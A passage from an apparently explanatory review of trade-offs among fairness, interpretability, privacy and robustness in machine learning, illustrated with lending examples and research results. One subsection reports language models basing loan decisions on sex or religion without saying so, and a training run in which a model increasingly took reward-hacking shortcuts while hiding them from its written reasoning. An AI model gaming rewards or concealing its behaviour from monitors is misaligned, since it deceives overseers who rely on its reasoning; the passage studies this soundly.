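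The theorem is a weaker objection to checklists than it may seem, because "certifying fairness" here means establishing that the groups' data have identical distributions, which is a very high standard. Two groups with different age profiles would fail it, and few people would call that difference unfair in itself. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application, and that a finite list can be enough for a limited purpose. If a regulator cares only about the averages of ten particular inputs, ten checks are enough.

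The undetected difference also shrinks as the list grows, if the criteria are well chosen. In the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after two criteria. However, an algorithm chose those two because they were the directions along which the data varied most, and a regulator would probably not recognise them as fairness criteria. The theorem still gives auditors a good reason not to call a system fair merely because it passed a fixed set of tests.

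### How far approximate fairness helps

A more practical reply to all these results is that nobody needs exact equality. If the bank's regulator accepts differences of up to five percentage points, the question is whether the bank can stay within that limit on every criterion at once.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score that nearly meets their three conditions must either predict nearly perfectly or involve groups with nearly equal base rates. In practice, base rates that differ by several points can be close enough. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, its precision is 89% in one group and 67% in the other, a difference of 22 points. With base rates of 30% and 25%, the same error rates give precisions of 77% and 73%, which is within the five-point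 tolerance. The theorem may therefore have little practical effect for a lender whose groups default at similar rates.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), by Bell and colleagues, develops this reply mathematically. One of its bounds applies to a model required to have equal accuracy, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. If the base rates differ and all three requirements are met exactly, the model's false positive rate must equal its false negative rate, which few lenders would want. If the regulator allows some tolerance, the two rates can differ by up to twice the tolerance divided by the gap in base rates. With a tolerance of five points and a gap of 30, they can differ by up to 33 points, so the bank has far more models to choose from. According to Dai and Xiao, Bell and colleagues also tested 18 real datasets and found plenty of models that were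 approximately fair by several theoretically incompatible measures.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much unfairness must still remain. For yes-or-no decisions, their measure is the gap between the groups' selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in their false positive and true positive rates (the true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags). This sum can't be smaller than the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the model's true and false positive rates. The model with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate has a true positive rate of 80%, so with base rates of 50% and 20% the minimum is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 points. This model is exactly at the minimum because it has no gap in error rates and refuses 45% of one group and 24% of the other, a gap of 21 points. A less informative model could be fairer by this measure,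 but it would be worse at telling defaulters from repayers.

Dai and Xiao conclude that developers should keep conflicting metrics and publish how much inconsistency they will accept. They argue that dropping a metric leaves out the people whose idea of fairness it expresses. This seems sensible, but the dispute then becomes how much inconsistency to accept. In a group with 100,000 creditworthy applicants, a false positive rate five percentage points higher means 5,000 more wrongful refusals.

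Researchers have also tried to prove that disparity is unavoidable for reasons other than incompatible criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies one such reason, which is that some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose that blue applicants have thin credit files, so that even the best possible model is wrong about 20% of them, while it could be wrong about only 5% of orange applicants. The bank can then equalise the error rates only by being wrong about at least 20% of each group, which harms orange applicants without helping blue ones.

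A second theorem in the paper, about learning from limited data, is weaker than its accompanying description. It shows that, for the least favourable data, the ratio of the two groups' error costs averages at least a quarter. Equal costs would give a ratio of one, so the bound doesn't rule out equality. Than also cites an earlier proof, more directly relevant to trustworthiness, that a learning procedure can't combine differential privacy, exact fairness and better-than-trivial accuracy.

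### Simplicity against fairness

Than's third theorem concerns models that are too limited to represent one group accurately, a problem that more data can't fix. Interpretable models are often deliberately limited to keep them easy to follow. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that simplifying a decision rule can make it less fair. They accept that such models can also help fairness, as many researchers expect, because auditors can inspect them.

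In their model, an institution such as a college or a lender ranks applicants and accepts them from the top until its places are filled. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has a list of features, which fully determine the applicant's merit regardless of group. The groups differ in how common these features are, and the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with merit.

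A rule counts as simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, and then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit. Decision trees work this way, and so does dropping variables. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average merit of the people it admits, and its equity, which is the share of them who are disadvantaged. They prove two theorems, which also assume that there are no coincidental ties between averages:

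- For every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.
- If a rule lumps together people of different merit and ignores group membership, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

For example, a college has 100 advantaged applicants, 60 of whom wrote strong essays, and 100 disadvantaged applicants, 20 of whom did. Merit depends only on the essay. To keep things simple, the college does not read the essays, so all 200 applicants are in one cell and it fills its places by lottery. The table compares this rule with three others, averaging the results of any lottery.

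| Rule | 20 places: strong essays | 20 places: disadvantaged | 80 places: strong essays | 80 places: disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 8 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Ignore essays, admit advantaged applicants first | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Admit strong essays first, ignore group | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then hold a lottery | 20 | 20 | 40 | 47 |

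The last rule does better than the simple one in every column, as the first theorem guarantees. The second rule illustrates the other theorem. An advantaged applicant has a 60% chance of having written a strong essay, and a disadvantaged applicant has a 20% chance. Once the college stops reading essays, this difference gives it a reason to favour the advantaged group, even if it cares only about quality. It had no such reason when it read the essays, because a strong essay is worth the same whoever wrote it.

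The general proof of the first theorem uses the same idea. If a cell contains people of different merit from both groups, the institution can usually move up some of the best disadvantaged applicants, whose merit is above the cell's average. In other cases it can move down some of the weakest advantaged applicants. Either change improves both efficiency and equity. The hard case is a rule in which every cell that mixes merit levels contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule always ranks some advantaged applicant above a disadvantaged applicant with identical features, and that partly correcting this also improves both efficiency and equity. For the second theorem, they split a cell by group. The advantaged applicants have the higher average, so they move up and the disadvantaged applicants move down.

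The incentive to use group membership can be strong. In another of their examples, an applicant is qualified if she has at least two of three skills. Advantaged applicants have each skill with a probability of 90% and disadvantaged applicants with a probability of 10%, and the groups are the same size. The institution will accept half of all applicants but can check only one fact about each. If it checks one of the skills, 91% of the people it accepts will be qualified. If it checks group membership, 97% will be, even though group membership has no effect on anyone's qualifications once the skills are known.

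Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these policies took effect. One interpretation is that some employers, no longer able to see records, relied more on race to guess what the records contained.

One limit of the theorems is that the improving rule may use group membership, as the last rule in the table does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this partly because disadvantage can mean something like geography or schooling, which institutions often lawfully consider. If the groups are races or sexes, the law may forbid using them. In the college example, the improving rule must use group membership. A quarter of the applicants with strong essays are disadvantaged, compared with two thirds of those with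 weak essays, so any rule that ignores group membership and admits more applicants with strong essays will admit fewer disadvantaged applicants.

For the same reason, the most accurate rule is not always the most equitable. With 20 places, a college that reads essays and ignores group membership admits about 5 disadvantaged applicants, compared with 10 under the lottery. But the lottery is not fairer to every disadvantaged applicant. One with a strong essay has a 10% chance of a place under the lottery and a 25% chance if the college reads her essay. She would be right to feel cheated by the simpler rule, even though it gives her group a larger share of places.

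The theorems also depend on a stronger form of disadvantage than lower average merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the advantaged group's average merit is slightly higher, 0.182 against 0.174, but the disadvantaged group does better both among applicants who have a certain feature and among those who lack it. This reversal within subgroups is an instance of Simpson's paradox. In this case, one of the simple rules can't be improved, and adding group membership to another helps the disadvantaged group. The theorems also don't establish how large an improvement will be. The proof often involves moving only a tiny fraction of a cell, so the gain could be negligible in practice.

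This kind of simplification is only one way to make a system understandable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The two-item scorecard described earlier probably counts as simple in their sense, because it gives each combination of answers its own total and so sorts applicants into four cells. A scorecard with twenty items, where many combinations produce the same total, is closer to a linear model. If the bank keeps a complex model and adds post-hoc explanations, it hasn't simplified the decision rule, so the theorems don't apply.

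### What outputs reveal about explanations

An auditor may be unable to tell whether post-hoc explanations hide unfair treatment. Suppose that two applicants with identical finances but from different groups both receive loans. One is told that her debts counted heavily against her, and the other that his income counted strongly in his favour. No test of the decisions would find anything wrong, but the bank seems to be applying different standards. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exclude this by requiring fair explanations to have the same distribution in every group among people who share all the features relevant to the task.

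They then argue that no post-hoc method can certify this if it sees only a model's inputs and outputs, because for any such method there is a fair model and an unfair one to which it gives the same explanations. They give a proof sketch, which uses a trick that earlier researchers demonstrated against LIME and SHAP, another popular method for ranking inputs. These methods feed a model altered applications, many of which are unrealistic, such as one from a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. A dishonest lender could build a model that relies on postcode for realistic applications and switches to a fair rule for unrealistic ones. An explanation based mostly on unrealistic applications would then miss the role of postcode.

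The sketch supports a narrower claim than Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion that better algorithms can never remove this limit. It assumes that the auditor has no access to the model's internal workings, and that the lender can distinguish the auditor's queries from real applications, or at least that the auditor never tries the cases that matter. If an auditor secretly submitted copies of real applications, the trick would fail on those. If a method could test every possible input, two models that gave the same answers on all of them would make the same decisions about everyone.

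There is also a gap between the definition and the conclusion. The definition concerns explanations, so if two models received identical explanations for every applicant, both sets of explanations would be equally fair. The result makes more sense as a claim about the model, namely that fair-looking explanations can't prove it treats the groups alike. Even then, being unable to certify that a model is fair is not evidence that it is unfair. An explanation of an honest lender's model may be perfectly accurate, although the auditor can't be certain of that from outputs alone.

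Even when nobody is dishonest, it is difficult to check whether group membership affects an explanation. An auditor would ideally compare the same applicant as a member of each group. Nobody can observe that, so the auditor has to match similar people or make assumptions about which of the applicant's features would have been different.

Interpretable models avoid the trick, because a hidden switch would be visible in their rules. Popoola and Sheppard judge that models such as scorecards can by design meet four of their five requirements for fair explanations. They judge that such models can partly meet the fifth, which is that people in all groups can understand and act on the explanations equally well. They offer no proof, but their assessment is in tension with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result, since a bank that simplifies its model may make fairness easier to check but harder to achieve.

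### Which conflicts are unavoidable

The conflict between group fairness criteria is the hardest to avoid. If base rates differ between groups and a model sometimes flags people wrongly, it can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups, unless it misses everyone who has the outcome. When base rates differ, an imperfect score also can't be both calibrated and balanced across groups. These conditions hold for most lenders. Both results rule out only exact equality, and the remaining differences can be small if the base rates are close or the model is very accurate.

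Simplicity conflicts with fairness under stricter conditions. The disadvantaged group must make up a smaller share of people at each higher level of merit, the simple rule must group people of different merit together, and the designer must be free to use any information the better rule requires, possibly including group membership. If the law restricts that information, the bank may have to choose between accuracy and equity, and the simpler rule will sometimes be more equitable. As for explanations, an auditor who can only query a model can't rule out every form of hidden unfairness, but access to the model's workings or to real cases would reduce or remove that limitation.

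None of these proofs shows that a model must give up accuracy to be understandable. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and by how much.

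## Experiments on models and data

To test whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate, a researcher can train an interpretable model and an opaque one on the same records, then compare their errors on records not used in training. To study other conflicts, the researcher applies a method that serves one requirement, such as privacy, and measures the effect on another, such as fairness. The results hold only for the models and data tested, so it helps to know why a conflict appeared as well as how large it was.

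### Do interpretable models predict worse?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, at least on structured data, where each input is meaningful by itself, such as income or the number of missed payments. In one example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool. She also objected to explaining opaque models afterwards, arguing that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong about some cases.

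A general reason to expect simple models to do well is that prediction tasks often have many almost equally accurate models, which use different inputs or combine them differently. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point this out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, and the statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect. Suppose a bank's neural network classifies 82% of applicants correctly, and the bank would accept any model above 81%. If thousands of very different models meet that threshold, some of them may well be scorecards. The bank could also look among them for one with smaller gaps between groups.

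The Rashomon effect doesn't guarantee that a good scorecard exists, and finding one can be hard. With 30 possible inputs, there are more than a billion ways to choose which to include, so ordinary training methods take shortcuts and can miss the best choice. Vidal and Ferry describe exact search methods. In 2016 Bertsimas and colleagues used one to find provably optimal regression models with few inputs, chosen from hundreds or even a few thousand candidate inputs. These models were significantly more accurate than those from a standard approximate method. A simple model may therefore do worse in a comparison because the researcher didn't find the best one.

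The case against Rudin is strongest for images and text. A single pixel means very little, and no one has built a scorecard that recognises faces. Even in lending, a small loss of accuracy can matter. If a scorecard is half a percentage point less accurate than a neural network, a bank with 200,000 applicants makes 1,000 more wrong decisions. But an opaque model is not necessarily more accurate. Vidal and Ferry cite a finding that opaque tools for predicting reoffending were no more accurate or fair than people without expertise. A bank therefore has to build both kinds of model and measure the difference, as a 2026 comparison of credit-scoring models, discussed later, does.

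### Twenty ways to do harm

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (reporting how sure a model is). For each of the twenty ordered pairs of these properties, it gives at least one way in which pursuing the first harms the second.

Some conflicts between requirements are clear without an experiment. To check whether its model treats racial groups equally, for example, a bank usually has to collect data on race, which it could then leak. Evidence for other conflicts comes from testing several methods. Song and colleagues tried six common defences against manipulated inputs, and all six made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a given record was in the training data. LIME's explanations can also help such an attacker, because the simple model that LIME fits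 around an applicant may differ if the applicant's record was used in training.

Reporting uncertainty can also conflict with fairness. Suppose the bank's model can output "will repay", "will default" or "could be either", and the bank wants the output to include the true outcome 90% of the time in each group. If blue applicants are harder to predict, the model will have to output "could be either" for more of them. The bank then meets its target for both groups, but its loan officers get less help with blue applicants.

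Cresswell concludes that harmful interactions are pervasive. The review supports this only weakly, because Cresswell deliberately looked for harms and left out cases where two properties help each other. One bad result is enough for an interaction to be listed, even if the harm was small or other methods avoid it. The mechanisms of three of the interactions are understood well enough to judge when they would affect a lender.

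### Explanations that fit some groups better

A post-hoc explanation is often a small model fitted to the decisions of a large one. The fitting procedure looks for the best match overall, and a small group contributes little to an overall average. Suppose a bank's neural network has assessed 900 orange applicants and 100 blue ones. It judges orange applicants mostly by their debts, but blue applicants, many of whom have thin credit files, mostly by how long they have been in their jobs. An explanation method compares two simple rules:

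| Rule in the explanation | Matches network, orange | Matches network, blue | Matches overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts only | 855 of 900 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
| Debts and time in job | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The method picks the debts-only rule. The bank can truthfully report a fidelity of 92.5%, but the explanation predicts the wrong decision for three in ten blue applicants.

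*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured gaps in explanation fidelity between groups on four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The researchers trained two kinds of opaque model and applied four explanation methods, some local and some global. The largest average gap between groups was 7%, and the largest shortfall for a disadvantaged group, compared with the overall average, was 21%. The second figure can be much larger because it covers only the worst-served group, while the first is an average over all pairs of groups.

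When Balagopalan and colleagues gave disadvantaged groups more weight in fitting the explanations, the gaps often narrowed but did not disappear. The table suggests that this weighting can lower fidelity for other groups. If each blue applicant counted nine times, the rule with both factors would fit best, but fidelity for orange applicants would fall from 95% to 90%. Group size is one cause of the gaps, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that another is information about group membership entering explanations indirectly, through other inputs.

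They also proved that the gap between two groups' selection rates in an explanation differs from the gap in the real model by exactly the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. Suppose the network refuses 30% of orange applicants and 45% of blue ones, while the small model used to explain it refuses 30% of each. The small model's average error is zero for orange applicants and minus 15 points for blue ones, so an auditor who relies on it sees equal treatment and misses a 15-point gap. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, an explanation can also be wrong about many individual blue applicants and still show the correct gap.

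Explanations can be worse for one group in ways other than fidelity. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also covers stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations. It doesn't count a difference between groups in how many factors the explanations list as a problem in itself, though longer lists may take more effort to read.

In ordinary records, men and women differ in more than sex, so a gap between the explanations for the two groups might arise because one group's cases are more complicated. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. Any consistent gap between the two sets must then come from the gendered words.

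Cresswell notes that explanations can also conceal a model's reliance on a sensitive trait. But they can expose unfairness too. A model might favour blue applicants for one reason and penalise them for another, so that the effects cancel and the refusal rates are equal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes testing for this by training a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of their decisions. If it predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the groups were treated differently. The gaps in fidelity complicate this conclusion, because the second model might be detecting differences that the explanation method introduced.

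### Private training and small groups

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of training records that differ by one person's record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stricter. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including someone's record makes any result at most 10.5% more likely.

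Neural networks normally learn in many small steps. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of records and works out how the model's settings should change to reduce its error on each one. This change is the record's gradient, and it tends to be large when the model is badly wrong about the record. The procedure then adjusts the settings by the average gradient. The standard private method, DPSGD, adds two operations:

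1. It clips the gradients, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
2. It adds random noise in proportion to the limit, to hide whatever influence each record still has.

Clipping is necessary because a fixed amount of noise can hide only a limited influence, but it reduces the influence of the records from which the model can learn most. Suppose a batch contains 90 orange applicants with gradients of length 1 and 10 blue applicants with gradients of length 5, because the model is often wrong about them. Without clipping, blue applicants supply 50 of the 140 units of correction, or 36%. If gradients are clipped to a length of 1, they supply 10 of 100, or 10%. The model keeps improving for orange applicants but corrects its mistakes about blue applicants much more slowly.

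Cresswell's review identifies this uneven clipping as the main reason that private training widens gaps in accuracy. The noise probably widens them further, because it obscures a pattern found in ten records more easily than one found in a thousand.

Part of this conflict seems unavoidable, because a model that no single record can influence much will struggle to learn from a handful of unusual ones. But the size of the effect depends on the data. If the bank had a thousand blue applicants instead of ten, the model could learn about them without relying much on any one. The bank could also raise the clipping limit, but it would then have to add more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. Leaving the small group out of the training data does not solve the problem, because the privacy risk then shifts to another group.

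Improving fairness can also weaken privacy. Methods that make a model fit a small group more closely can lead it to memorise that group's records, which makes them easier for an attacker to detect. Saifullah and colleagues found that private training with DPSGD severely reduced the fidelity of post-hoc explanations across many kinds of model and data.

### Training against manipulated inputs

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on manipulated inputs. For each training record, the procedure searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer despite the change. Cresswell reports that this tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and to widen the accuracy gaps between classes, partly because some classes are harder to tell apart than others.

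Suppose that orange applicants who repay have debts of about 30% of income, and those who default about 60%. For blue applicants the figures are closer, at 42% and 52%. Adversarial training may alter each applicant's figure by up to eight points in whichever direction is most misleading:

| | Repayers' debts, before and after | Defaulters' debts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 30% → 38% | 60% → 52% |
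| Blue | 42% → 50% | 52% → 44% |

Orange repayers still have lower debts than orange defaulters, so the model can keep using debts to judge orange applicants. Blue repayers now have higher debts than blue defaulters, and a model flexible enough to treat the groups differently will learn to ignore blue applicants' debts. It then does worse on blue applicants who have not manipulated anything, because it rates one with debts of 42% no safer than one with 52%.

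The classes in such experiments need not be groups of people, but the example shows how the effect would carry over if the repayers and defaulters in one group were harder to tell apart. Adversarial training is a response to attackers who can alter the inputs, so a bank that checks incomes and debts against independent records may have little need for it.

Fairness measures can also reduce robustness. If the bank changes its model so that more blue applicants narrowly pass the cut-off, small changes in their data are more likely to reverse the decision. Cresswell cites work by Tran and colleagues that found this effect. On average, fairness methods moved training records closer to the boundary between decisions.

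### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Like any other explanation, this reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that refuses a loan can write a sensible paragraph about the applicant's debts even though the applicant's sex affected the decision.

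Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. They had one language model suggest features that might influence decisions and rewrite each application in two versions, for example with a man's name and with a woman's. The model under test then decided on both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an influence as undisclosed if it met two conditions:

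- The decision changed in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
- The model cited the feature in at most 30% of its responses in the cases where its decision changed.

In the loan task, sex had an undisclosed influence on five of the seven models, which approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often. In hiring, it influenced five models by 2.8 to 5.1 points, again in favour of women. The undisclosed effects of race and ethnicity all favoured the minority group. Three models were more likely to approve loan applications that showed good English, which could work against immigrants.

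Two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion mattered. Across all 2,500 applications, Claude approved minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed.

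To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain features, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The effect sizes are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues treat them as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline effects, but estimates that pass strict tests tend to be too high by chance. Rewriting the applications may also have sometimes changed more than the intended feature, though a quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for problems of this kind.

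The method also defines disclosure broadly. A model that mentioned an applicant's heritage but dismissed it as irrelevant counted as having disclosed it, even if heritage affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often made such remarks. The method found 30 undisclosed influences in the other six models but excluded 27 of them for Grok, ten because Grok mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not significant.

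Training can make a model's stated reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured how often the model engaged in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score in training without properly doing the task. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

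As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts grew in line with their signs, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought its behaviour was improving.

This was a small run, separate from any released model. In a similar run that Google did without the pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic unintentionally exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about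 8% of training episodes. A developer can avoid this conflict by penalising only what a model does, but must then tolerate reasoning that openly discusses misconduct.

### Conflicts as competing demands for stability

In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these conflicts have a common form. Each requirement is that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's record is added or removed, and robustness when the model is used in new conditions, such as another hospital. Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. Accuracy, as usually measured, rewards a model for using any pattern that helps predict the outcome, including patterns that the other requirements rule out.

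One proposal is to use causal models to decide what to ignore. A causal graph is a diagram of which factors influence which others. A developer can use it to block only the unacceptable routes by which a factor such as age affects a prediction.

Their simulation concerns whether hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days. In 6,000 invented patient records, age affects readmission in three ways: through laboratory results, through the type of insurance and directly. Binkyte and colleagues treat only the route through laboratory results as legitimate. Hospitals also have different policies, which affect readmission, and leave different artefacts in medical images, which don't. The simulation compares five methods:

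| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory results, insurance and image artefacts | Fairly accurate, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds noise to all of these inputs | Less accurate, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises different average predictions for the two age groups | Fairer, but less accurate, and relies more on the artefacts |
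| Partial causal knowledge | Varies insurance type in the training examples and adds data from more hospitals | Best at an unfamiliar hospital |
| Full causal graph | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fairness penalty can't distinguish the route through insurance from the route through laboratory results, so it weakens both and loses useful medical information.

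The success of the full causal graph is less informative, because much of it follows from how the simulation measures success. Fairness means that predictions don't change with insurance type, and a model without insurance type as an input meets this automatically. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from legitimate inputs, which is 100% for a model with only legitimate inputs. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a sound test of explainability would need human participants. The accuracy result is also hard to interpret, because only this method received the hospital's identity as an input, while the others had to infer it from the artefacts.

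The larger difficulty is that the method used the true graph, which was available because Binkyte and colleagues had written it. A bank does not know exactly how postcode, employment and debts influence each other, and a wrong graph could lead it to block a harmless route or leave a harmful one open. The fourth method's results suggest that partial knowledge may be enough for some purposes, but that method had training data from six hospitals, while the others had data from two in the robustness test.

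A graph also cannot determine which routes are acceptable. If people in some postcodes default more often because local employers have closed, one person may see this as a legitimate risk factor and another as the result of past discrimination. Binkyte and colleagues accept that such disagreements are about values. Their approach therefore reduces some conflicts by adopting a particular view of fairness. In the simulation, the two age groups still have different laboratory results, so a model that uses those results will flag the groups at different rates. Anyone who wants equal selection rates would consider that model unfair.

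### From experiments to systems in use

A bank that repeated these experiments on its own model would face problems that researchers can partly avoid. One is that some groups are small. If the bank tests its model on 40 creditworthy blue applicants and the true false positive rate is 20%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 32% by chance. With 4,000 applicants, the range would be roughly 19% to 21%. Ferrara warns that standard audits often raise false alarms about small groups for this reason, and the problem gets worse when auditors look at combinations such as older blue women. Some groups have too few people for an audit to reach a conclusion.

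Experiments also tend to change one thing at a time. A real lender may need privacy, fairness and explanations in the same model, and the combined trade-offs could be larger or smaller than separate experiments suggest. In Binkyte and colleagues' simulation, removing insurance type improved both fairness and privacy, because that input had harmed both. In other cases, clipping might undo part of the improvement from a fairness method. Cresswell recommends measuring every relevant property after each change, since few published experiments cover more than two or three.

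Finally, most of the people in these experiments are represented only by records in a dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues found in a simulation that less faithful explanations could lead to less accurate decisions about some groups. A real loan officer might ignore the explanation, notice that it makes no sense and telephone the applicant, or trust it more than it deserves. Measuring the model alone would not show how the officer responds.

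## Studies of users, developers and people subject to decisions

Experiments can directly measure how users of an AI model, such as loan officers, respond to explanations. In a typical experiment, volunteers decide a series of cases with advice from a model, with or without explanations, and researchers count how often they follow good and bad advice. The researchers know the right answer in each case, whereas a bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But most of the volunteers are members of the public working online, and their mistakes do not affect real applicants.

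### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80 applicants out of 100, and a loan officer follows 70% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. She makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following good advice and 6 by overriding bad advice. If explanations persuade her to follow 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations, she makes 74 correct decisions, but she also accepts 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 14. If the model were right about only 40 applicants, the same change would reduce her correct decisions from 46 to 42.

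*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which implies that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most studies.

The type of explanation seems to affect how well people use AI advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used two prediction tasks to compare feature-based explanations, which show how much each input counted, with example-based explanations, which show comparable cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw feature-based explanations were less accurate than people who had no AI. Example-based explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice without making them less accurate when the advice was wrong. This result is encouraging, but the comparison was exploratory and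 should be repeated before a bank redesigns its screens around it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, found smaller effects. It tested advice based on several types of input, given either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for broken-down advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore came from people accepting good advice more often, and they accepted about three in five wrong recommendations with or without explanations. Breaking the advice down measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, so giving users more detail can make this problem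 worse.

Explanations have helped some experts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a study in which factory inspectors checked circuit boards using heatmaps that marked suspicious areas. The heatmaps raised the share of defects they found from 82% to 93% without slowing them down. One likely reason is that an inspector can look at the marked component and see whether it is faulty. A loan officer who reads that a model relied on an applicant's short employment history cannot similarly check whether the applicant will default.

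*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance (accepting wrong advice, or inappropriately leaving a decision to an AI) into two kinds. One kind gives users explanations so that they can judge how reliable the system is. The other gets them to consider the evidence themselves, for example by having a loan officer record her decision before she sees the model's. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that designs of this second kind, called cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance. They seem more promising for lending because they don't depend on the officer spotting an error in the model's explanation. However, they take more of her time, and the bank may have bought the model to save time.

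### Why perceived trust is not appropriate reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system instead of watching what they do with it. Truss and colleagues, for example, recruited 128 people online and showed each of them charts explaining the predictions of seven models, including one for credit risk. Participants saw every chart both on its own and with a text about it written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

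The texts raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were larger among people who had rarely used such charts. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but the results for those 75 were very similar. The pattern was the same in a smaller study with an older language model, GPT-4o.

The participants made no decisions, so these ratings can't show whether anyone relied on the models appropriately. The experiment also did not compare correct predictions with incorrect ones, so its average trust scores don't distinguish useful trust from harmful trust.

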